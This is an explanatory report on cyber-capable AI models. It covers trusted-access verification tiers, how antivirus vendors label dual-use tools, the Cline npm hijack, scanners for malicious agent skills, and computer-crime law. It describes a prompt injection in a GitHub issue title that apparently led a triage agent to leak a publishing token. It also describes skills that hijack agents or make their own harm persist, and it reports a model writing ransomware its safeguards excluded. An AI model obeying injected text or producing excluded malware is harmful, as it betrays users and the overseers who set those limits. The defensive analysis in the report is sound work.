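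OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and didn't intend it to be much more capable, so the contrast in the second row largely reflects how readily the models comply, not what they can do. OpenAI chose these examples to explain its access levels, and they don't show how reliably the models behave this way. Even approved users of GPT-5.5-Cyber met many refusals in the completion test described earlier.

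### What companies check and what they take on trust

Anthropic can compare a passport with a face, a firm's name with a business register, and an accreditation with the issuer's public list. It asks for evidence it can look up independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These checks can establish who is applying, where they work and some of what they have done.

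Anthropic mostly trusts testing teams to have permission for each test. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance, but Anthropic's list of required evidence doesn't include the authorisations themselves. Checking them all would be a lot of work if a team ran 200 tests a year, and some would describe weaknesses that nobody had fixed yet.

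The tester who strayed from the hospital's server to its supplier's machine could pass every check of identity and experience. OpenAI's policy prohibits dual-use work done "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization", as well as work with malicious intent. That covers this case, but OpenAI still has to find out that the supplier never agreed to the test.

Companies can enforce some security rules through software. Anthropic's console keeps a workspace inactive until its API key settings comply, and OpenAI checks that an organisation has the required security set-up before letting it use GPT-6 Cyber. Background checks on staff are harder to confirm from outside, so Anthropic relies on the organisation's statement that it has done them.

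No document can prove an applicant's future intentions. An applicant might be honest when applying and start stealing data after losing a job. A certificate in offensive security is evidence of skill, but some of the attackers described earlier also had security training or internships.

Anthropic bans requests with stated malicious intent in every tier, along with extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and physical damage. A Specialized user with permission to test a power grid would break the rules by asking for help blacking out a city. If the same user asked only for a test, without giving the reason, Anthropic would have to judge the request from its content and the account's history.

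### The case for trusted access

The main argument for giving verified users wider access is that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Defenders also use this argument against a ban on capable models. OpenAI's April plan also predicts that advanced hacking ability will almost certainly spread around the world, so withholding the best models wouldn't stop attackers for long.

Verification could also deter some people by giving them something to lose, even though it doesn't show what they intend. A criminal with a disposable account can open another after a ban, but a tester who misuses an approved account has already supplied a passport and an employer's name, and might get every colleague's access revoked.

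Helton (2026), a red-team operator (someone who plays the attacker in authorised tests), compares these programmes with the "know your customer" rules for banks in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Under those rules, banks verify a customer's identity, learn what normal activity looks like for that customer, and examine riskier customers more closely. Similarly, if an AI provider knows that an account belongs to a testing firm, a scan of a client's network is less surprising. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters.

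A rough calculation shows what the checks can achieve. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 50 are malicious, and the checks turn away 80% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones:

- Malicious applicants approved: 20% of 50 = 10
- Honest applicants approved: 90% of 9,950 = 8,955
- Malicious share of approved users: 10 ÷ 8,965 = 0.11%, down from 0.5%

(These numbers are invented.) The programme denies wider access to 40 attackers who would have it if all 10,000 people did, but gives it to ten who would otherwise have had the ordinary model. It is worthwhile if the 8,955 defenders prevent more harm than those ten cause, which seems plausible when the defenders maintain software that millions of people use. This is less clear for a model that could help one person take down a power grid, so it makes sense for Anthropic to check applicants for such a model most carefully.

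### What applicants report

There is little public evidence of how the programmes work in practice. Helton applied to Anthropic's programme in April, after Claude Code blocked a question about new settings in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. Approval took a few days. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, by the German blogger van de Meer (2026), describes a similar experience in September. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped mid-session and an older model took over, so van de Meer went through the verification process the same day.

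Anthropic now aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for the Specialized tier. A firm that wins a one-week contract could finish the job before Anthropic decides. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier can use that tier while they wait. Approved users may still meet refusals and blocks for work their tier permits.

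Helton's more worrying finding was that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ransomware after the approval, even though the approval excluded it. Helton concluded that the verification "wasn't exactly robust" and that the remaining restrictions were closer to suggestions. This was one professional's test of an older version of the programme. Helton doesn't describe making the same request before approval, so the safeguard may have failed for reasons unrelated to verification.

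The rules of the three programmes don't include figures for rejected applicants, removed users or confirmed abuse, which would help settle several of the disputes below. For example, if Anthropic reported removing five of 5,000 approved users for attacks, outsiders could compare that rate with the rate among ordinary accounts, though they would still have to allow for undetected abuse.

### Independent researchers

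Independent security researchers can join Anthropic's Defense tier or OpenAI's Blue tier but can't apply for the higher tiers. Anthropic's older programme had only one level of access. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email from September that appeared online, lists "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" as unblocked uses. On the newest models, authorised penetration testing belongs to the Red Team tier, which individuals can't join however skilled they are.

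The companies can reply that individuals are harder to verify. A freelancer may not be listed in a business register and may have no security department or colleagues who might notice suspicious behavior. Individuals can also benefit without direct access to a powerful model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A product that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a suggested fix gives the user no way to ask for an exploit. Anthropic is also providing $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

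This helps a volunteer who maintains a program and wants to fix it, though it does little for a researcher who needs a working exploit. Excluding individuals would be easier to defend if they abused access more often than employees of approved firms, but the companies haven't published evidence of that. For now, the rule seems to depend mainly on how easily a company can check an applicant.

### Who decides who is a defender

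The companies began with organisations they selected themselves. In April, Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) reported that those three were among the first to receive Claude Mythos. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google didn't publish its selection criteria when it restricted an earlier cybersecurity model in July. Fairwind's page now lists the kinds of organisation Google wants, but doesn't define a bad ethical record.

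Decisions about who gets access can affect competition as well as security. A large security company with early access might find flaws that a smaller rival can't, and use that advantage to sell its services. Organisations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, so Google both judges them and wants their business. OpenAI tries to separate sales from access decisions, and under its rules a purchase doesn't guarantee access.

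A European electricity company that wants Specialized Access has to pass a review involving the US government, and may have to describe how it plans to attack its own grid. The US government may know more than Anthropic about threats to infrastructure, so its help could make the review more accurate, but the company may still be uncomfortable with a foreign government taking part.

Somebody has to decide who gets wider access, and AI companies can see misuse of their own models better than most outsiders can. Published criteria make these decisions less arbitrary. Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts for Red Team Access and lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days, but it also judges the new application. An independent appeal would be useful, especially for small firms whose contracts depend on access.

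OpenAI argued in April against limiting powerful models to only a few approved partners. Many small hospitals, schools and water utilities can't run such models themselves, so OpenAI plans to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. These organizations would get some of the protection but would depend on what the intermediaries chose to offer.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

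An approved account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one because it has fewer safeguards and provides a good explanation for suspicious activity. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who worked entirely on stolen API keys, would presumably have benefited from a testing firm's key.

The programmes' security rules are meant to stop intruders from using an approved user's access. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. For GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation must also list the network addresses from which it will connect. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense tier will no longer accept long-lived API keys, which would make a key left in a public software package much less useful. These measures don't help as much if an intruder takes over an approved tester's computer after login, because the requests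 then appear to come from the expected person, device and address.

An insider doesn't need to steal anything. Anthropic limits the number of people with Red Team or Specialized Access, and every administrator counts towards the limit. If an organisation exceeds it, all of the organisation's workspaces lose access until it complies. Suppose each approved person has a 0.1% chance of abusing the access in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

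1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance is about 7.2% for 75 people and about 2.5% for 25. The individual risk is invented, but the calculation shows why a smaller team is safer even if its members are no more trustworthy.

Monitoring is the main protection after approval, although dishonest testers are hard to tell from honest ones. Some organisations' internal use is also exempt from Anthropic's data retention rules, which leaves the company with less evidence to review. Those organisations need to keep good records of their own, and someone other than the testers should examine them.

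### Models outside the programmes

Like account monitoring, trusted access programmes don't cover open-weight models, so a criminal who fails a background check can download one instead. The programmes can still give defenders a head start until those models catch up.

The head start for selected security teams can be short. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and released it first to these teams (Cornelißen, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers 13 days later, on 10 November, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar early release of the previous model, which reached the public about two weeks later.

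The defenders' advantage may last longer than those dates suggest if the public versions have stricter safeguards. Even so, defenders still have to fix a flaw after finding it. A cloud company might scan its own code and install a fix within 13 days, while a hospital that depends on a supplier's software could still be waiting for a reply from the supplier.

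## How security companies separate malware from legitimate tools

AI companies can ask applicants for a passport or a contract before they relax a model's safeguards. A company that makes antivirus software usually has to classify a program without knowing who installed it or why. It can use five main kinds of evidence:

- A signature is a pattern from software that analysts already know to be malicious.
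- Behaviour is what the program does when it runs, such as encrypting every document on the disk.
- Origin covers who published the program, how they published it, and how many other computers have it.
- Disclosure means telling users what the program does and when it is running.
- Consent means that the user agreed to the installation and can stop or remove the program.

A signature matches the same file on every computer, but consent can differ from one computer to the next.

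### Published criteria

Microsoft publishes the criteria behind Defender, the antivirus program in Windows. Its main labels are:

| Label | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Microsoft hasn't seen enough of the program to judge it | A newly released program |
| Malware | The program compromises the user's security | Ransomware, password stealers, "hacktools" |
| Unwanted software | The program takes choice or control away from the user | Installing other software without permission, hiding that it is running |
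| Potentially unwanted application (PUA) | The program isn't malware but belongs to a listed category | Bundled software, programs that try to evade security products |

Defender tries to block software labeled as malware. If software is labeled a potentially unwanted application (PUA), Windows can warn the user and let them decide, according to Microsoft.

Most of Microsoft's malware categories describe something harmful that the program does. The hacktool category is broader, because it includes any tool that "can be used to gain unauthorized access to your device". Read literally, that definition covers much of the software penetration testers use. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, puts hack-tools under potentially unwanted applications instead. Two products can therefore label the same program differently even if their makers agree about what it does.

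Kaspersky classifies legitimate programs that can do damage in the wrong hands, such as remote-administration software and password managers, as riskware. Some of these detections carry the label "not-a-virus". One riskware type, RiskTool, includes programs that can hide files or stop other programs. According to Kaspersky's *not a virus:RiskTool.Win32.Miner* entry, such a program is no threat if the user or a system administrator installed it. Kaspersky leaves riskware detection off by default because it thinks users should decide for themselves. This spares honest users many warnings, but users who never change the setting may get no warning about a program that an intruder installed.

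MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue divides software into tools and malware. MITRE (2020) defines a tool as software that defenders and testers might use as well as attackers, and malware as software "intended to be used for malicious purposes by adversaries". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives the example of PsExec, a utility for running programs on other computers, which criminals use although it was not made for them. The catalogue includes legitimate software that attackers have used, so it lists the Windows task scheduler command alongside ransomware.

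### The hijacked Cline release

All of these distinctions came up in February 2026, when somebody altered the coding agent Cline so that it installed OpenClaw. The sequence was roughly this:

1. Cline's maintainers had an AI agent sort the problem reports that users filed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Khan, in *Clinejection*, disclosed on 9 February that the title of each report went straight into the agent's prompt. A stranger could therefore word a title as an instruction.
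2. Somebody obtained the token that Cline's maintainers used to publish new versions.
3. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, that person published version 2.3.0 on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. It included an added instruction to install OpenClaw. The Cline program itself was identical to the previous release.
4. The maintainers published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the altered one as obsolete seven minutes later.

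The official advisory confirms that the token was stolen but doesn't explain how. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account by the security blog grith.ai, which attributes the theft to a prompt injection in the title of a problem report. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to a particular report with an injection in its title. Together with Khan's earlier demonstration, these accounts make a good circumstantial case for prompt injection. If that explanation is right, an agent with no harmful purpose gave the attacker a way in, much like the hijacked agents described earlier.

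LWN reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours. That figure is plausible, because *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads over 30 days, or an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. Fewer people may have been affected, since automated systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly.

### How both labels can be right

GCVE's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classes the altered release as malicious code but describes OpenClaw, which was installed without authorisation, as a legitimate project. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* (2026) also calls OpenClaw "non-malicious". These statements are compatible because the malicious classification applies to the release, not to OpenClaw.

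| What is being classified | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cline 2.3.0 | Malicious | An impostor altered it to install another program |
| OpenClaw | Legitimate | It was the same public program that many people install on purpose |
| The copy of OpenClaw on a victim's computer | Unauthorised | The owner never agreed to it |

The malicious label is less obvious under Microsoft's criteria. Microsoft lists installing software without permission under unwanted software, and it defines a "downloader" as malware that downloads other malware, but OpenClaw isn't malware. The better argument for calling the Cline release malware is that it deceived people, who trusted Cline's maintainers and received a version from somebody else.

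The attacker's motive remains unclear. Plate, who works for the security company Endor Labs, thought the attack had "more the character of a prank", because it used a simple installation step to add a program that wasn't malicious. Plate also judged the impact low, partly because the altered release didn't start OpenClaw's background process, and saw no need for victims to change their passwords. One LWN reader noted that OpenClaw does nothing until it is connected to a model, and guessed that the attacker wanted to inflate its installation figures. Others suspected a joke. The label applies whatever the motive, because the owners hadn't consented.

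David Shipley of Beauceron Security took the attack more seriously. The company's *Compromised npm package silently installs OpenClaw on developer machines* quotes him as saying the attackers "effectively turned OpenClaw into malware" that security products wouldn't stop. He expects security companies will have to label OpenClaw as either a potentially unwanted application (PUA) or malware.

Labeling an agent as malware would block it for owners who want it, so a warning that it is a potentially unwanted application (PUA) seems better. But an agent that openly does what its owner asks doesn't clearly fit most of Microsoft's PUA categories. A possible exception is "poor industry reputation", which depends on whether other trusted security companies already detect the agent.

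### Remote-support software and attack agents

WinVNC lets a technician see and control another computer over the internet. Kaspersky calls it a necessity for system administrators, but has also recorded incidents in which intruders secretly installed it. Analysts therefore have to look at how it got onto the computer. Kaspersky gives a similar example with the chat program mIRC. Malicious programs that install mIRC for their own use usually put it in the Windows folder, so finding it there almost always means the computer is infected.

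Consent is harder to assess when the intruder obtains it by lying. Suppose an employee gets a call from someone claiming to be from the IT department and installs a remote-support program at the caller's request. The employee agreed to the installation, the program comes from a reputable company, and its window shows that a session is active. The best evidence of a problem may be that the employer's real help desk uses a different product.

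Openly available attack agents such as PentAGI fit several labels. PentAGI is a tool by MITRE's definition, since penetration testers can use it. It would probably be a potentially unwanted application (PUA) under F-Secure's scheme and riskware under Kaspersky's, while a literal reading of Microsoft's hacktool category would make it malware. The choice of label may matter more to testers than to victims, because an attacker can run the agent on a rented server that the victim's antivirus program never examines. Testers have the agent on their work computers, where an antivirus program that labels it malware could delete it in the middle of a job.

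The owner's consent also isn't enough when the likely victims are other people. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) describes a browser skill that openly advertised ways around websites' checks for automated visitors. The ClawHub marketplace gave it a "malicious" verdict even though the person installing it might have wanted those features. Koc and colleagues compare this verdict to the hacktool and PUA labels, and argue that a marketplace can reasonably refuse to distribute a program that enables abuse.

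### Scanning skills before installation

ClawHub checks skills with three scanners. VirusTotal runs a skill's files through about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. A static analyser looks for risky patterns in the text and code without running the code. SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, assesses a skill's instructions to the agent and how much access it requests. A language model then weighs the results, along with information about the skill's origin, and gives a verdict.

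Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the results for 67,453 skills at the end of May 2026.

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analyser flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

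The scanners rarely agreed, mainly because they examine different things. VirusTotal is good at recognising malware in the files that come with a skill, while SkillSpector concentrates on instructions and permissions. The table can't show which scanner was most accurate, because the verdicts come from an AI system rather than human reviewers.

A SkillSpector warning often describes a risk that the owner may be happy to accept. For example, one skill copied its user's meeting notes to local files and received a risk score of 100, but ClawHub judged it clean because it was open about what it did. ClawHub judged a skill for controlling Roku television devices suspicious because it included poorly disclosed ways of sending commands, even though it came from a known OpenClaw maintainer and did its advertised job.

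### How often scanners are right

To measure a scanner's accuracy, researchers need skills already known to be harmful or harmless. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 harmful skills and 4,000 harmless ones in *MalSkillBench*. They generated most of the harmful skills with AI and kept those that caused the intended harm in an isolated environment.

| Scanner | Harmful skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
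|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, without a language model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Most of Sentry's warnings would be wrong in a marketplace where few skills are harmful. If 206 of ClawHub's 67,453 skills are harmful, a scanner with Sentry's rates would find about 203 of them but also flag about 15,750 harmless ones, so only 1.3% of its warnings would be correct. With VirusTotal's rates, about 40% of the warnings would be correct, but the scanner would miss 162 of the 206. *MalTool* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests on agent tools, where VirusTotal missed nearly all the malicious ones and flagged no harmless ones.

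VirusTotal's detection rate was 66 percentage points higher on the 703 harmful skills that Guo and colleagues had collected from real repositories than on the whole set. Two accounts had published 81% of those 703 skills, and most delivered conventional malware. A marketplace that judged VirusTotal only on recent attacks could therefore be badly unprepared for a different kind of attack.

Results for the same product also vary between studies. Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, detected 91% of harmful skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), 36% in Guo and colleagues' test, and 2.5% in *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It also flagged 55%, 10% and 1% of harmless skills, respectively. *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted any alert as a detection, while *MaliciousSkillBench* counted only serious alerts and scanned only each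 skill's main instructions. A detection rate therefore means little without the alert threshold, though differences between the skills tested may also explain part of the gap.

*MaliciousSkillBench* also trained its own detectors. The best one wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when it had trained on other skills from the same sources, and 62.4% when the sources were unfamiliar. It still detected 95.6% of the harmful skills from unfamiliar sources, but apparently by treating anything unfamiliar as suspect.

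### When the harmful part is a sentence

Signatures work best when the harmful part of a program keeps a recognisable form, but a plain-language instruction can be worded in many ways with the same effect, and none of them has to look unusual. Of the 703 real harmful skills, 86.3% included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Many legitimate skills also have prerequisites, so a scanner has to establish whether the extra program is genuine and whether the task needs it.

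Suppose one skill backs up passwords and another formats invoices, and both use the same sentence to tell the agent to read the user's saved passwords. Only the backup skill has a good reason to do this. Guo and colleagues conclude that whether a skill is malicious usually depends on whether its requests fit its advertised purpose. A list of forbidden phrases can't be used to check that fit.

Language models can compare a request with the advertised purpose, but they don't do it reliably. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses one, detected 99.2% of skills with harmful code, 74.8% of those with only harmful instructions, and 35.8% of those that made an agent put biased or false content in its answers. Sentry's scanner detected 97.6% of the instruction-only attacks, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of harmless skills. Plain-language attacks are less reliable for the attacker because the agent has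 to obey them. In Guo and colleagues' tests, 75.8% of them worked, compared with 94.5% of attacks through code.

### When the agent acts as its user

Running a skill in a sandbox lets analysts observe some of its behaviour. Truong-Le and colleagues had an AI reviewer judge 80 harmful and 60 harmless skills, and varied the evidence the reviewer received.

| Evidence | Harmful skills detected, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
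|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 54 | 21 |
| Content and static analysis | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox behaviour | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

Behaviour helped most because it let the reviewer catch more harmful skills and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. The sample is small, though, and five errors in 60 are consistent with a true error rate of about 4% to 18%. Each sandbox run lasted at most five minutes, so a skill could behave well throughout and do harm later.

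Behaviour is harder to interpret on a real computer, where the agent acts with its user's permissions. If a harmful skill makes an email assistant forward a contract to a stranger, the security software may record only the usual program sending mail from the usual account. MITRE advises organisations to collect data on the use of valid accounts, but notes that such use would rarely justify an alert without further context. Agents probably make that context harder to establish because they may do the same job differently each time.

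Some skills attack the agent instead of the computer. Guo and colleagues found one that changed an agent's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again. This is a form of persistence, but a security product that monitors only the operating system may not detect it.

### Looking past the product's name

Defenders can reply that they don't need to decide whether OpenClaw is malware, because they can look for unapproved installations and for behaviour that doesn't fit the job. Endor Labs' detection system caught the altered Cline release without needing a signature for OpenClaw, by comparing the release with the previous version. The comparison showed a new installation step, a different publishing account, and a missing record of where the package had been built.

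A company could apply the same idea to its own computers by keeping a list of approved agents, skills and credentials. If OpenClaw appeared on a payroll computer without approval just after an update to another program, the company would have good reason to investigate, regardless of how its antivirus vendor labeled OpenClaw. The same check would work for an unexpected copy of WinVNC or PentAGI.

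This approach takes work and produces its own false alarms. Developers constantly install new components, and honest maintainers sometimes change how they publish. Plate notes that a program can depend indirectly on hundreds or thousands of packages, too many for anyone to check by hand. Most people at home have no list of approved software. An approved agent with an approved skill can also do harm, and its behaviour might be the only sign of that harm.

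Koc and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks, including sandbox tests for behaviour that the other scanners can't observe. The results are hard to combine. If one warning had been enough to block a skill, ClawHub would have blocked 35,600 of its 67,453 skills. If it had required all three scanners to agree, it would have blocked only 468 and let through at least 192 of the 206 that it judged malicious.

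## Intent and authorisation in criminal law

A criminal court has to decide whether a particular person is guilty, whereas an antivirus program can block a file even if nobody is to blame for it. In computer-crime cases, guilt usually depends on whether the person had permission for the access and on what they knew or intended.

A tester who strays onto a supplier's machine may mean well but lack permission, and an administrator who has permission to open customer records may still sell them.

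The US Supreme Court considered a case like the administrator's in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that under the ruling, people exceed their authorised access if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not if they obtain permitted information for an improper purpose. In the US, the administrator might therefore escape a hacking conviction for opening the records, although prosecutors could still bring other charges over the sale.

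### Using a tool and supplying one

The main international treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention of 2001, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). Articles 2 to 5 cover acts such as accessing a computer, intercepting data, or damaging files. These acts are offences only if a person commits them intentionally and "without right". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, access with the owner's authorisation, including for testing, is not a crime.

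Article 6 deals with the tools. It covers people who make, sell, obtain, distribute or possess them, even if nobody has used them yet. The drafters wanted to prevent a black market in hacking tools, but many of the same programs are useful to defenders. They considered two simple rules and rejected both:

- A ban limited to tools designed exclusively for crime would have excluded dual-use tools, but the drafters feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove it.
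- A rule covering every tool, including legally produced ones, would have made guilt depend entirely on the person's intent.

As a compromise, Article 6 of the Convention on Cybercrime applies to programs designed or adapted "primarily" to commit a computer offence. The Council of Europe expects this to exclude most dual-use tools. Prosecutors must also prove a direct intent that somebody use the program for such an offence. The article expressly protects tools for authorised testing.

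Article 6 of the Budapest Convention does not require passwords and access codes to be designed primarily for crime, since passwords are not normally made for that purpose. An API key would probably be covered too, as "similar data" that gives access to a computer. Countries may opt out of much of Article 6, but not out of the ban on selling or distributing passwords and similar data for criminal use. Someone who sells stolen API keys to attackers could therefore commit an offence before any attack takes place.

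National laws differ in how much prosecutors have to prove about the tool and how much about the person.

| Law | The tool | The person | Authorised testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Designed or adapted primarily for a computer offence | Intends somebody to use it for one | Expressly protected |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any article, including a program | Intends criminal use or, when supplying it, believes that such use is likely | No separate exception, but testing with permission isn't the offence in question |
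| German Criminal Code, section 202c | A program whose purpose is unlawful access to data or its interception | Is preparing such an offence | Not an offence, according to the Constitutional Court |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | No general offence of making hacking tools | Helps with an intrusion or conspires to commit one | Permission makes the access authorised |

### What "likely" means in the UK

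Section 3A makes it a crime to make or supply an article intending it to be used in a computer misuse offence. It is also a crime to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in one, even if the supplier would prefer that it wasn't.

That second test could be a serious problem for security developers. Suppose a developer publishes an attack agent for penetration testers, 10,000 people download it, and the developer expects 50 of them to be criminals. Any given copy has a 0.5% chance of going to a criminal, but at least one copy will almost certainly be used for crime. The developer is probably safe if "likely" refers to each copy, but if it refers to the product as a whole, nearly everyone who publishes a popular security tool could be guilty.

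The first reading seems better, because the offence concerns the article a person supplies. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, also tells its lawyers to consider whether a tool is widely available through legitimate channels and has many lawful users. But this is guidance for prosecutors, so a court could take a different view. The developer's position would be much worse if one buyer had asked for help getting into a named company without permission, because the developer would then have a specific reason to believe that buyer's copy was for a crime.

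### The German Constitutional Court's decision

Section 202c took effect in 2007 and alarmed German security professionals because it refers to programs "whose purpose" is an offence without explaining how to determine that purpose. A security company's managing director, a university lecturer and a computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

In May 2009 the court refused to hear the complaints because it thought the complainants faced no real risk of prosecution, but they still got most of what they wanted from its reasoning. A program isn't covered merely because it is suitable for crime, or even especially suitable. Someone must have developed or modified it intending it to be used for an offence, and there must be outward evidence of that intention, such as the program's design, or sales and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use.

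The court dealt separately with testers who obtain real malware. The malware might meet the definition, but a tester who uses it with the system owner's agreement isn't preparing a crime. This protects defensive use of criminal tools, as long as the tester has permission and doesn't pass the tools to people who may misuse them.

By this reasoning, an open-source attack agent such as PentAGI would probably be lawful in Germany if its makers published it for testers. The same code might be unlawful if somebody modified it for theft and sold it on a criminal forum. This is an argument by analogy, because the court was considering programs that a person operates step by step.

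### Good faith without permission

Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy telling federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, even when the system's owner hasn't agreed to it. The researcher's sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and the work must be designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the findings mainly to improve the security of such systems or their users. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet isn't acting in good faith.

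The policy might help the tester who strayed onto the supplier's machine, if they caused no damage and reported what happened. But it doesn't change the statute. The supplier could still sue under the CFAA, and state prosecutors could apply their own laws. The policy gives a researcher in another country no protection there.

Several European governments have considered putting similar protection into law. The German justice ministry published a draft exemption in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed two days later. Portugal enacted an exemption in December 2025 for researchers who meet strict conditions, including reporting promptly and using no harmful methods. That month, the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defence for researchers.

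The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime follows the Budapest model on tools, including the protection for authorised testing. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, where more than 60 countries signed it. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies or otherwise joins it, and signing alone doesn't count towards the forty. Even then, each country would have to create the offences in its own law before prosecutors could use them.

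### NanoCore

American prosecutors have won convictions against two makers of remote-access programs. Both claimed their products were for legitimate administration, so their cases give some idea of what counts as evidence against a toolmaker.

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, which let its operator control another person's computer, steal passwords and secretly turn on the webcam. Federal prosecutors in Virginia charged him with helping his customers break into computers, but didn't accuse him of breaking into any himself.

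The evidence in his plea papers included his promotion of NanoCore on Hack Forums, a website where many members openly discussed breaking into computers. He also ran Net Seal, a software licensing system, and used it to help another programmer, Zachary Shames, distribute a program that recorded victims' keystrokes. According to the Justice Department, Shames' program went to 3,000 people, who infected 16,000 computers with it.

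Huddleston's defence appeared reasonable. He told the Daily Beast in 2017 that he had written NanoCore as an inexpensive tool for administrators and had disabled the copies of customers who used it for hacking. Disabling those copies could show that he opposed the crimes, but also that he knew about them and continued selling to the same market.

Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, so the case did not go to a jury. He admitted that he intended people to use his products maliciously, and a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison in February 2018.

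### LuminosityLink

Colton Grubbs of Kentucky sold LuminosityLink for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers. He publicly described it as a tool for system administrators, but admitted in his plea agreement that he knew many customers used it to control computers without their owners' permission.

| Evidence | What Grubbs did | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Advertised secret installation, password theft and the use of other people's computers for attacks | Hard to find one for all three together |
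| Customer support | Helped buyers who were using the program on victims | Support staff may not know whose computer a customer is controlling |
| Concealment | Advertised that antivirus software wouldn't detect or remove the program | A tester may need to find out whether an antivirus product works |
| Known buyers | Continued selling although he knew about the crimes | A seller can't investigate every customer |
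| Conduct before the search | Hid a laptop and other evidence when he learned that the FBI was coming | Fear, perhaps, but this also suggests that he knew he was in trouble |

Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, but together they make the claim about administrators hard to believe. Administrators rarely need to install software secretly on computers they manage, and they have no reason to use those computers to attack other people's websites.

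Grubbs pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to access computers unlawfully, conspiring to launder money, and removing property to prevent its seizure. He received 30 months in prison and gave up 114 bitcoin, then worth about $725,000.

These two cases show what prosecutors look for, but they are weak precedents. Both men admitted their intent, so no appeals court decided how much evidence would have been enough without an admission. Someone who sells an AI attack agent on a criminal forum and helps buyers use it against their victims would be in much the same position as Grubbs. OpenClaw's makers are in a very different position because they publish its powers and risks openly and don't advertise it for use against other people. Their knowledge that some criminals use it wouldn't by itself prove that they want to help those criminals.

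### Whose permission counts on someone else's website?

A person who has an account on a website may want an agent to use it, while the website's owner has forbidden agents. This is the dispute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an optional agent, the Assistant. A shopper who is logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find a product. It then works like this:

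1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the shopper's browser.
2. The browser sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers return instructions, such as which link to open.
4. The shopper's browser follows the instructions and contacts Amazon.

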